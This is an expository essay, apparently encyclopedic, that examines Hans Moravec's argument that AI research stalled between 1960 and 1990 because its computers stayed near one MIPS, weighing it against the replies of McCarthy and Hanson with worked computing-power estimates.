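# The argument that AI research stagnated for lack of computing power

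## What the claim says and how computing power is measured

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that artificial intelligence (AI) research made little progress from about 1960 to 1990 because its computers stayed slow. Computers became far more powerful over that period, but the machines AI researchers could afford stayed near one million instructions per second (one MIPS). Faster machines reached the laboratories in the 1990s, and programs soon began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles. Moravec took this timing as evidence that AI had been short of computing power. Many of his colleagues disagreed. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's thesis adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Others thought the programs lacked knowledge of the world.

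Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the claim its best-known wording. He wrote that AI "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years, and that while general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS". He claimed that AI's machines stayed at one speed, that the field stagnated meanwhile, and that the slow machines caused the stagnation. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Moravec also argued that if ability follows hardware, machines should approach human performance once cheap computers match the power of the brain, which he expected in the 2020s.

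Moravec came to the question through robot vision. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he went to Stanford University in 1971 and took his doctorate there in 1980, with McCarthy and Tom Binford as advisers. For his thesis, he used a large computer to steer a robot carrying a television camera by remote control through obstacle courses, which took about five hours. He then moved to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where he ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005.

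That background explains much of his disagreement with his adviser. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that simple stereoscopic vision had convinced him in the early 1970s that the laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly underpowered. His *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million and gave it as a reason for the field's "disappointing progress". People who wrote reasoning programs did not run into this limit every day. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec granted that their confidence in existing machines was defensible in the 1970s, when inference and game-playing programs performed at modest human levels. On the same machines, a single image filled the memory, and serious analysis of it took hours.

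### Speed, quantity and price

An instruction is one elementary step of a computer, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or comparing two values and jumping to another part of the program. MIPS counts how many millions of instructions a machine performs each second. It is a rough measure, because an instruction on one design may do more work than on another. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, raised this objection in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges between Moravec and his readers. He thought MIPS figures would serve for order-of-magnitude estimates and not much more. Moravec replied that his numbers for recent machines came from several standard test suites, which usually agreed within a factor of two. That is accurate enough for an argument about thousandfold or millionfold gaps, but his reply does not cover the machines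 of the 1960s.

In this debate, a computer's speed also indicates roughly how much memory it has. Moravec held that useful computers have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so that a machine can run through its whole memory in about a second. A "one-MIPS computer" is therefore slow and also has only about one megabyte of memory.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Researchers count the computation that goes into modern AI systems in FLOP, since training a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP may take an ordinary computer several instructions, because it has to fetch the numbers and store the result. A one-MIPS machine therefore usually performs fewer than a million FLOP per second.

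Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI systems, calculates it by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the time they ran and by the fraction of that speed they achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. One version of ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image-generating network, took 2,500 chip-days at a peak of 125 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and 30 percent use, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. For older systems, Epoch AI counts integer operations where those were the relevant ones, so comparisons across decades are approximate.

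Price-performance is the computing speed a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moravec plotted it as MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per $1,000 of computer.

These measures can vary independently, and much of the misunderstanding of Moravec's claim comes from confusing one with another. A one-MIPS computer carries out 60 million instructions in a minute and about 600 billion in a week, so we can't tell how much computing went into a laboratory's results just from knowing that it had a one-MIPS machine. Moravec's 1998 article gives the example of EQP, a theorem-proving program that settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996 after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. That comes to about 150 trillion instructions, which a one-MIPS machine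 could also have performed in a little under five years.

Price-performance can improve while the speed of the computers in use stays the same. According to the figures in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), AI projects used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, all running at about one MIPS. A dollar bought a thousand times more speed, but the field used the gain to get cheaper and more numerous computers, not faster ones. Today, the computing power used in training is growing faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, while the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Developers make up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer.

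### Three kinds of program

Computing power does not matter equally to every kind of AI, and the debate involves three.

Symbolic programs search and reason by trying sequences of rules until one reaches the goal. The programmer represents a problem, such as a chess position or a logical formula, in symbols and supplies the rules for changing them. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially as problems get larger, which is called combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A one-MIPS computer that spent one instruction on each sequence would finish the six-step search in one second and the twelve-step search in eleven and a half days. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Both sides of the argument can cite this arithmetic, because slow computers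 can search only small problems, and fast computers can search only slightly larger ones unless somebody finds a way to avoid most of the search.

Knowledge-based programs also work with symbols, but their builders put most of their effort into writing thousands of facts and rules about a subject, and use a fairly simple procedure to draw conclusions from them. The most ambitious example is Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge. When people enter the facts by hand, progress depends mainly on how fast they can write them, so a faster computer helps little.

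Neural networks contain no hand-written rules of this kind. They consist of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. The standard way to train one is backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. The cost is easy to estimate. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, running one example forward through the network takes about two FLOP per connection, and working backward from the error takes twice as much again, so that

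training compute ≈ 6 × connections × examples × passes through the examples.

Training a network with 100,000 connections on 10,000 examples for 100 passes takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A one-MIPS computer would need about a week if each FLOP took one instruction, but several weeks in practice because each FLOP takes more than one. With ten times the connections and ten times the examples, the one-week estimate becomes nearly two years. In such cases, the speed of the machine quite directly limits what a researcher can try.

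### Three meanings of "lack of computing power"

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the speed of the median researcher's computer or the fastest computer available to any AI researcher. Total computation is another possible measure, and the choice of measure affects what would count as evidence.

Moravec's usual phrase, the power available to "individual AI programs", suggests he meant the power of the typical researcher's machine. Hanson pointed out that if this is what matters, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied that handing all the equipment to one percent of the sites would multiply their computing power a hundredfold, worth about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political fallout would probably cost the field 90 percent of its funding. He then built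 a toy model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when ordinary computers become powerful enough. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware brings the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten researchers brings it to year 14, but only if those ten could make all the discoveries in time, and Moravec did not believe they could. He argued that progress takes trial and error and a good deal of luck, which "depends on having enough lottery tickets", so even on his own account computing power was not the only input. Hanson replied, rightly it seems, that the model was incomplete until somebody specified how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines, which neither man did.

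If the claim depends on the largest machine that any AI project used, rather than the laboratory average, a few exceptions could refute it. Hanson suggested the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that some AI groups had before 1990. Moravec answered that it was awkward to program and got very little use, but he conceded that a few areas, chess above all, did have supercomputer power. Both sides can use these exceptions as evidence, because they show what happened when an AI problem did get a fast machine.

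The total computation spent on a result is a separate measure from speed, because a slower machine can do the same work by running longer. Moravec had run learning programs on a few dozen machines for weeks over holiday periods. A theorem prover's result is just as useful after five weeks, but a robot must compute its answer in time to avoid a collision, which is perhaps why Moravec, a roboticist, measured computing power in MIPS. Running longer also helps little when a program does not fit in memory.

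The stall is hard to find in total training compute, at least for systems that learn. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the training compute of 19 milestone systems rose from about 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP between 1952 and 2010, doubling every 21 months. If that rate held between 1960 and 1990, training compute grew about a hundred-thousand-fold, almost exactly the growth that Moravec gave for computers in general but not for those used in AI. The evidence is thin, since it covers only 19 systems over 58 years, all picked because they became milestones, and leaves out purely symbolic programs. But even if AI's machines stayed at a constant speed, training compute could have grown because programs could run for longer. A one-MIPS computer executes 3 × 10⁴ instructions in a few hundredths of a second and 3 × 10¹³ in a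 year, so the earliest learning systems could grow enormously before a fixed speed limited them.

### The rival explanations

Moravec's position is the hardware-first view, that the computing power available to researchers sets the pace of AI progress. McCarthy's is the missing-ideas view, that existing computers were fast enough and AI needed conceptual advances. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful, and thought that existing computers could achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough. The missing-knowledge view is that programs failed because they contained too little information about the world. Hanson argued a version of this against Moravec. He noted that many AI researchers had long avoided vision and speech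 because those problems looked limited by computer speed, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge. If they were right, the successes Moravec cited come from a skewed sample and are weak evidence about the rest of AI.

McCarthy and Moravec agreed on more than their slogans suggest. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. Moravec told Hanson that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second, and that other bottlenecks would appear if there were a sudden glut of hardware. They disagreed about which shortage was holding the field back at the time.

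Part of the claim is historical, namely that AI's machines stayed near one MIPS and that the field stagnated. If either is false, the hardware-first view has much less to explain. The harder part is what would have happened with different machines or programs. If the hardware-first view is right, a 1975 program should gain a lot of ability when run on a 1995 computer. If the missing-ideas view is right, that program should fail in roughly the same ways, only sooner, and the gain should come from running a 1995 program on the 1975 computer and waiting. If the missing-knowledge view is right, neither swap should achieve much unless the newer program also brings more facts or data. Nobody can rerun a whole field this way, but chess comes close because old chess programs run on new machines, and neural networks come close because researchers still train them by backpropagation.

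## Moravec's case that computing power set the pace of AI

Moravec made his case in two stages, 22 years apart. In 1976 he compared a computer with the human visual system and concluded that the computer was about a million times too slow. In 1998 he added a historical argument that AI had stagnated while its computers got no faster, and had advanced once they did. With a shortfall that large, a few years of faster computers should hardly have mattered, yet he thought they had mattered a great deal. He explained this with a scale, taken from robot vision, of what a machine can do at successive speeds.

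### A computer measured against the eye

Moravec's 1976 essay starts with the computing time for a simple operator, a calculation that a program repeats at every pixel of an image, using that pixel and its neighbours. His example subtracts the average brightness of the neighbourhood from each pixel, which removes gradual changes in brightness and leaves the edges. He estimated that a carefully hand-coded version would take at least ten seconds for an image of 256 by 256 pixels on the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories in the 1970s. At roughly one instruction per microsecond, that is about 150 instructions per pixel. An image of a million pixels is about sixteen times larger and would have taken 160 seconds, but it would not have fitted in memory.

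For the human side, he treated the million fibres of the optic nerve as an image of a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he supposed that it applies a thousand operators to each image. The eye takes in about ten images a second. That gives

1,000 operators × 10 images per second = 10,000 operators per second, each on a million pixels.

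The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to run one such operator, which made the gap 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then reduced this by a factor of ten because a general-purpose machine can skip operators that a particular picture does not need. This made the visual system equivalent to about 100,000 PDP-10s.

The weakest step is the assumption that each layer of the cortex does as much computation as a layer of the retina, which biologists had studied in much more detail. But even if only one cortical layer in a hundred did that much, the PDP-10 would still be a thousand times too slow.

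The estimate also depends on how efficiently the task is implemented. Moravec assumed efficient machine code. Interpreted Lisp, the language of much AI research, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers, while engineers who rewired the same components for this one task would have needed far fewer. He saw a trade-off between human labour and computing, because the less time a programmer spends on a program, the more slowly it runs. A laboratory short of computing power must therefore spend more of its researchers' time on programming, even for problems that its machine can just about handle.

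As a check, Moravec compared the PDP-10 and the brain using a measure from information theory. His "compute power" is the number of bits needed to specify which of its possible next states a system enters, divided by the time t the change takes. When N next states are equally likely, it equals log₂(N)/t. In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions differ only in order and produce the same result, and after subtracting this redundancy he got 8.5 million. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent in every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He called the ratio of the brain's compute power to the PDP-10's "about a million", though his figures put it nearer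 five million.

This second estimate is weaker than the first because Moravec cut the computer's figure by two-thirds for redundancy but made no such cut for the brain, where neurons surely do not all act independently. He later turned against the approach. In 1998 Sandberg proposed counting the signals passing between groups of neurons, which gave 10 billion MIPS for the brain. Moravec replied that counting neural switching events is not a very useful way to measure computation, because what matters is the end result. According to his 2004 recollections, his own figure for the brain rose from about one trillion operations per second in his first estimate to ten trillion in the mid-1980s and a hundred trillion in the late 1990s.

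Moravec expected the hardware to arrive soon. The price of electronic components had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought microprocessors would make it fall a hundredfold in the next five and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 he estimated that $1,000 bought the parts for a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, and that by 1986 $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s. In much of the rest of the essay, he designs a network that would let so many processors exchange messages, and versions of the languages Lisp and Algol that would spread work across them.

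This forecast was far too optimistic. According to Moravec's 1998 account, one MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought about a thousandth of the computing power he had forecast for 1986. The comparison is rough, since the earlier price was for parts bought in bulk and the later one for a finished personal computer. The error is only weak evidence against the hardware-first view, because nobody got the machines whose effect he was predicting. He had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, and by the end of the 1970s he could see that no government would pay for one.

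### Engines before wings

Moravec thought the shortage also distorted the kind of research people did, and he explained this using the history of aircraft. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult when the engine is too weak for its weight, as with Samuel Langley's steam-powered machines, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers can then improve the wings by testing aeroplanes that already fly, however badly.

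Moravec compared AI researchers to people designing the perfect wing without an engine. He claimed that they already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but could not run them, so they spent their working lives looking for methods that needed less computing, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He argued that faster machines would let researchers test rival methods against each other. Faster machines would also reduce the work of programming, since a compiler that uses a lot of computing time can turn a quickly written program into an efficient one. The improved tools would then help build the next ones.

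Moravec's analogy with flight depends on his claim about brute force. A shingle flies with a big enough engine because air pushes on a bad wing much as it does on a good one. It is less clear that running a bad reasoning program a million times faster would make it a good one, and Moravec did not list the brute-force solutions he had in mind. The obvious method for chess was to search more moves, but it is hard to say what the brute-force method for understanding a story would have been in 1976. McCarthy disagreed with Moravec on this point.

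Moravec had a biological reason for expecting that methods would be found. He counted several lines of animals, including octopuses, birds and mammals, that had separately evolved considerable intelligence with quite different brains. Evolution had no theory of intelligence and worked by trial and error, so he concluded that engineers could do the same. Ability also seemed to increase with the number of neurons. A thousand neurons are enough for a slug, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion for vision with images, and about a hundred billion for animals near human intelligence. In 1998 he estimated that natural intelligence had taken no more than 10¹⁸ survival experiments to evolve, and he took that as a sign that engineers could manage the search. When the physicist Włodzisław Duch objected that the machine needed the proper structure as well as speed, Moravec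 asked whether a mouse, with a brain a thousand times smaller than ours, could achieve human intelligence. That is a good argument that scale is necessary, but it does not show that a programmer who has the scale will find the structure.

Moravec also had to explain why so few colleagues agreed with him if the gap was as plain as he claimed. In the early days, he wrote, many people suspected that the machines were much too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would make up the difference. When results stayed sparse, researchers ignored the problem. He attributed this partly to wishful thinking and a feeling that nobody could do anything about it, and partly to fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also accused the most influential people of snobbery, because they wanted AI to be like theoretical physics and expected the rest to be easy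 once somebody found the laws of intelligence. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket engineers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

These are guesses about motives, and Moravec based them only on his acquaintance with the field. Fear for funding in particular does not explain McCarthy, who had heard the argument and answered it openly.

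A year later Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, reworked the essay and narrowed the claim. He listed successes, including a program that did symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than most experienced people, and a chess program that had just won the Minnesota Open on a machine about 20 times faster than earlier chess computers. He wrote that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems in the functions for which people "are specially wired", such as seeing and hearing. The narrower claim is easier to defend because people do algebra slowly and badly, so a slow computer can compete, whereas sight uses a large part of the brain. It also helps his opponents, since Moravec concedes that the machines of 1977 were fast enough for some problems.

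Moravec also noted that the largest scientific computers of 1977 ran about a hundred times faster than the PDP-10 model that had been the AI standard until then. This was awkward for his argument, because it meant that AI research had centred on machines that buyers had chosen even though far faster ones were available.

### What a robot can see at each speed

In neither of the 1970s essays did Moravec argue that AI's computers had stopped improving. He argued that they were too slow, which is a different complaint. The history came in the 1998 article, together with the scale that made sense of it. Moravec drew the scale from thirty years of work on computer vision:

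| Speed | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did on long trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
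| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The scale applies to programs that must run in real time. For the last row, his evidence was programs that took about an hour to find objects in a bin of parts on a 10-MIPS machine. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine executes in under four seconds. The software already existed and needed only more speed to be useful in a robot, which for a roboticist is about as direct as evidence for the hardware-first view can get.

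The lower rows are harder to interpret. They record the speed of the machines on which people first got a task to work well, but programs had also improved by then, so the scale cannot separate the effect of faster machines from that of better programs. A 1998 road-following program might have run on a 10-MIPS machine with some loss of reliability, or a 1980 program might have failed at 100 MIPS.

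Moravec argued that computer speed determines which methods are worth using. At one MIPS, the best programs came from programmers who optimized every instruction by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program can weigh its input against many hypotheses with many adjustable parameters, and a learning procedure sets those parameters better than an overworked programmer can. His example was programs that read printed text. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, followed by programs that learned entirely from examples. If he was right, crediting the progress of the 1990s to learning methods does not refute the hardware explanation, because those methods became worth using only when machines could run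 them.

To extend the scale up to human ability, he again used the retina. It delivers about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and robot programs need about 100 instructions for each, so

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec equated the retina with about 1,000 MIPS of computing power. The brain is about 100,000 times larger by volume, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. By this measure, a 100-MIPS robot had roughly the brainpower of a housefly. He argued that even a computer a million times less powerful than a human brain would improve visibly if it became ten times faster, because there are many useful abilities between those of a sponge and those of a human.

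### The big freeze and the thaw

In Moravec's account, funding largely determined which computers AI researchers used. In the 1950s the few AI centres used the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of one MIPS. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government kept up moderate support for AI in case it suddenly succeeded, and the laboratories bought medium-sized machines for a few million dollars each. By 1970 the field looked less promising, and military money shrank as the Vietnam war wound down. The main centres then worked for nearly a decade on ageing PDP-10s, which ran at just under one MIPS. Stanford got a 1.5-MIPS model in the late 1970s as a gift from the manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but many more groups now shared it, and they bought Digital's VAX, which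 cost $100,000 and ran at one MIPS. A few years later each researcher could have a Sun-3 workstation for $10,000, also at about one MIPS.

The mechanism is simple enough to write down:

speed of each machine = money spent per machine × speed per dollar.

A researcher's machine gets no faster if spending per machine falls as quickly as speed per dollar rises. By 1990 one MIPS cost $1,000 in a personal computer, one ten-thousandth of the mid-1960s price given in Moravec's book preview. Moravec called the resulting standstill in speed the "big freeze". Researchers did benefit during it, because they no longer had to wait their turn on a shared machine and far more of them had a computer. Moravec blamed the freeze mainly on necessity, but also on habit and "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough".

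The same mechanism explains why the freeze ended when it did. Once one MIPS cost $1,000, nobody had a reason to buy a cheaper machine, so every further improvement went into speed. Moravec wrote that the power available to a single AI program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later caption to the same history, gives 1,000 MIPS for 2000.

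Moravec credited many successes to the growth in computing power. Machines read text, recognised speech and even translated languages. Robots, which in the 1980s could not reliably cross a room, drove across the country, crawled over Mars and found their way along office corridors. He described these successes as old seeds, long thought barren, that were suddenly sprouting, implying that researchers had already had many of the ideas and lacked only the machines to run them.

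Some of Moravec's dates conflict. The book preview gives 30 MIPS for 1995 rather than 1994, a minor difference. But in the article, he writes that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS "at the close of the 1980s" and that AI programs were still at one MIPS in 1990. Both can be true only if AI researchers were using machines ten times slower than ones they could easily have bought. His chart alone cannot show whether they were, which would take evidence about the machines laboratories actually used.

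The timing is suggestive, but the trend in the power of the machines used in AI changed only once, around 1990, and in nearly every branch at the same time. Anything else that changed around then would fit the dates equally well. One of Moravec's own examples, the speech recogniser Sphinx II, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing hardware when Carnegie Mellon demonstrated it in 1992. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. The chart and the date can't show how much of the gain came from the hardware and how much from the recordings.

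Moravec looked for better evidence in the exceptions to the freeze in computing power. Since about 1960, computer companies had lent chess programmers their fastest machines for publicity, and chess programs had improved steadily through the freeze, up to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thought oil exploration and intelligence gathering had also had regular access to the largest computers, but their results were secret.

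### The argument in steps

Moravec wrote for a popular audience and never set his argument out formally. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Seeing, hearing and moving as people do takes vastly more computation than AI's computers could supply, by a factor of about a million in 1976.
2. From about 1960 to 1990, the computers available to individual AI programs stayed near one MIPS, while computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful.
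3. Over the same three decades, AI made little progress.
4. In the few areas that did have fast machines, chess above all, performance rose as the machines got faster.
5. After 1990 AI's machines became hundreds of times faster, and within a few years programs succeeded at reading, speech and driving.
6. The necessary methods and knowledge either existed already or were within reach of ordinary trial and error, once researchers had machines on which to try them.

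Moravec concluded that AI had progressed slowly mainly because computers lacked power. He expected AI's abilities to keep rising as hardware improved, and to match human ability when cheap computers reached about 100 million MIPS.

Readers can check Moravec's claims about the freeze, the stagnation and the thaw against purchase dates and published results. These claims establish at most that progress and computing power moved together. To show that computing power set the pace, Moravec also needed the claim that methods were within reach, which he supported least. His evidence for it was the analogy with evolution and the impression that old ideas had begun to work. McCarthy denied this claim, and researchers who blamed a lack of knowledge denied it for a different reason.

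Moravec's estimate of the gap between computers and the brain does not depend on his account of the freeze in laboratories' computing power. If some laboratories turned out to have had 10-MIPS machines in 1980, the history would need correcting, but those machines would still have been far slower than the visual system. Likewise, evidence that the brain does much less computing than Moravec supposed would not refute his history of the laboratories.

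### Whose computer counts?

Hanson asked whether the typical or the fastest computer sets the pace of AI. His question matters to the second premise, because a chart of typical machines is irrelevant if the fastest one sets the pace.

Moravec first explained why AI researchers had not bought faster computers. A minor reason, he wrote, was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need them. He gave money as the major reason, since even the few million dollars spent on AI over the decades would not have paid for a serious supercomputer and its upkeep. This seems inconsistent with his book preview, where he wrote that AI projects of the mid-1960s had access to machines costing $10 million. Perhaps the preview referred to using other people's computers and the reply to buying them, but he did not say so.

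Cheap special-purpose machines had also disappointed Moravec. They usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that built the Connection Machine, and tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a model with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. The result was discouraging for his own 1976 proposal to link a million processors, although that design would have let any processor send a message to any other, whereas the Connection Machine linked them in a grid. It complicates Hanson's question, because the fastest machine on paper may not be the fastest for a given program.

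Moravec objected that if the equipment were pooled, the field would lose most of its funding. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the sites would still give each site ten times as much, so by Moravec's logic AI should still have gained.

His estimate that pooling would have gained about seven years is also too low for the period in dispute. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, which takes about seven years when computing power per dollar doubles annually, as it did in the late 1990s. By Moravec's own figures, it doubled only every two years in the 1960s and 1970s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would have put the chosen laboratories about thirteen years ahead.

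He then built a toy model with four scenarios, based on a few round numbers. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year one, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Computing power must therefore increase a millionfold, which takes about twenty doublings.

| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with the baseline | Year in which the hardware is fast enough |
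|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

In the table, concentrating the hardware by a factor of k brings the date forward by log₂(k) years. Moravec seems to have moved only the computers to the remaining researchers and forgotten the salaries he had saved. If that money also goes into hardware, the ten researchers get nearly 200 times the baseline and the date moves to about year 13, so the omission makes little difference. Extra spending increases computing power linearly, while waiting increases it exponentially. This also explains his answer to another commentator, David Villa, who asked why nobody spent twenty or forty million dollars on a crash project. Moravec thought such a project would need hundreds of millions, and he preferred to work patiently toward about 2020 rather than campaign for something that might bring AI a few years sooner.

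The table gives the year in which the hardware suffices, but not the year in which so few people would have found the methods. Hanson pointed out the odd consequence that if adding people did not make research less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all work now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec conceded to Hanson that if AI researchers suddenly received a glut of hardware, something other than computing power would hold them back. His example was a handful of researchers given 100 teraops (100 trillion operations per second, or 100 million MIPS), which is exactly his estimate for the human brain. So he believed that computing power set the pace of AI given the people, methods and machines the field had at the time, not that a laboratory with brain-sized hardware would soon have a human-level machine.

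His argument that discoveries take many attempts and some luck is also hard to reconcile with his history. If progress depends on how many people are trying things, the freeze should have been a good time for AI, because the falling price of a one-MIPS machine put computers in the hands of many more researchers. He could reply that no number of attempts at one MIPS will make a robot follow a road if road-following takes 100. That reply works for vision, where he had a scale of speeds, but he had no such scale for reasoning or language, where most of his opponents worked.

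## The reply that computers were fast enough and ideas were missing

In May 1976, McCarthy replied to a draft of Moravec's essay with about a page of remarks. He doubted that the ideas of the day would suffice even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. This is fairly modest, since he was claiming only that speed might not be enough. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he also made the much bolder claim that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision", but he gave no argument for it. The "perhaps" matters because Moravec had built his case on vision.

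One of McCarthy's smaller remarks comes closest to supporting the bold claim. Moravec had noted that all modern animals more than a few cells in size have neurons, and inferred that networks of neurons must have overwhelming advantages. McCarthy called the inference fallacious because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He allowed that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec might only have been comparing neurons with hormones, which is the comparison in the draft. But the principle also applies to Moravec's estimate of the visual system. A designer who can use methods unavailable to evolution may need far fewer operations than the brain to get the same result. The brain's computing power would then be enough for intelligence but not necessary for it.

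McCarthy shared Moravec's general optimism and conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power. But he rejected the claim on which the comparison with aircraft depended, that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. He called it "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to argue against it.

### One picture in two days

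By Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operator to a million-pixel image, and the visual cortex applied a thousand. So the computer should need

1,000 operators × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds

to do for one picture what the visual system does, or about 44 hours. McCarthy put the figure for the KL-10, a newer and faster model, at 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. He added that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If a brute-force solution existed, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it.

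A slow computer delays a result but doesn't prevent it. If anyone had known how to program a computer to interpret images by brute force, Moravec could have started the program on Friday evening and had a full interpretation of one photograph by Sunday afternoon. Nobody had even a slow program that could do this.

A million pixels did not fit in the machine's memory, but a program could have read the picture from disk in strips, because each operator needs only a pixel and its neighbours. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, in which people can make out most scenes, did fit. By the same figures, processing it would have taken under three hours on the older machine and about half an hour on the KL-10.

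I think the test refutes the claim that the solutions were known. Moravec had counted the operators but could not say what most of them compute. Biologists knew roughly what the retina does, but nobody could have written down the thousand operators of the cortex. The test doesn't show whether researchers would have found the operators sooner on faster machines.

Moravec's best reply is his own point that faster machines would let researchers test rival methods against each other, because research takes many trials. At 160,000 seconds a picture, trying 1,000 versions of a vision program on ten pictures each would take about 50 years on the PDP-10 and ten years on the KL-10. On a machine a million times faster than the PDP-10, it would take 27 minutes. The computer time that Moravec had already used would have been enough to process a handful of pictures for a demonstration, but far too little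 to find out which method to demonstrate.

This answer works only if the number of trials is manageable, and Moravec argued that it would be. The number of trials needed to find the best assembly all at once grows exponentially with the number of parts. Building in stages takes far fewer trials, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. With ten candidates for each of twelve parts, there are a trillion complete assemblies, but four groups of three parts need only 4 × 1,000 trials, plus a smaller search for how the groups fit together.

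Building in stages works only if researchers can tell whether a part is good before the whole machine works. In vision they often can, because anyone can look at the output of an edge-finding program and see whether it found the edges. It is much less clear how to tell whether part of a common-sense program is good. The argument from trial and error is therefore strong for the problems Moravec worked on but weaker for McCarthy's.

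Moravec's thesis robot later gave some support to both men. In a letter of June 1980, McCarthy (1980) praised its program as the first to reach a goal that computer scientists had pursued for almost 20 years, in surroundings with ordinary objects as obstacles. The robot took hours to complete its course, which supported McCarthy's argument that a working method could be demonstrated on a slow machine. But he also noted that the work had involved carefully optimizing programs to run as fast as possible, and Moravec had complained in 1976 that slow machines used up researchers' time in this way.

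McCarthy's comments did not change Moravec's mind. His 1978 version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, still put the gap at a factor of one million.

### How far a faster machine can search

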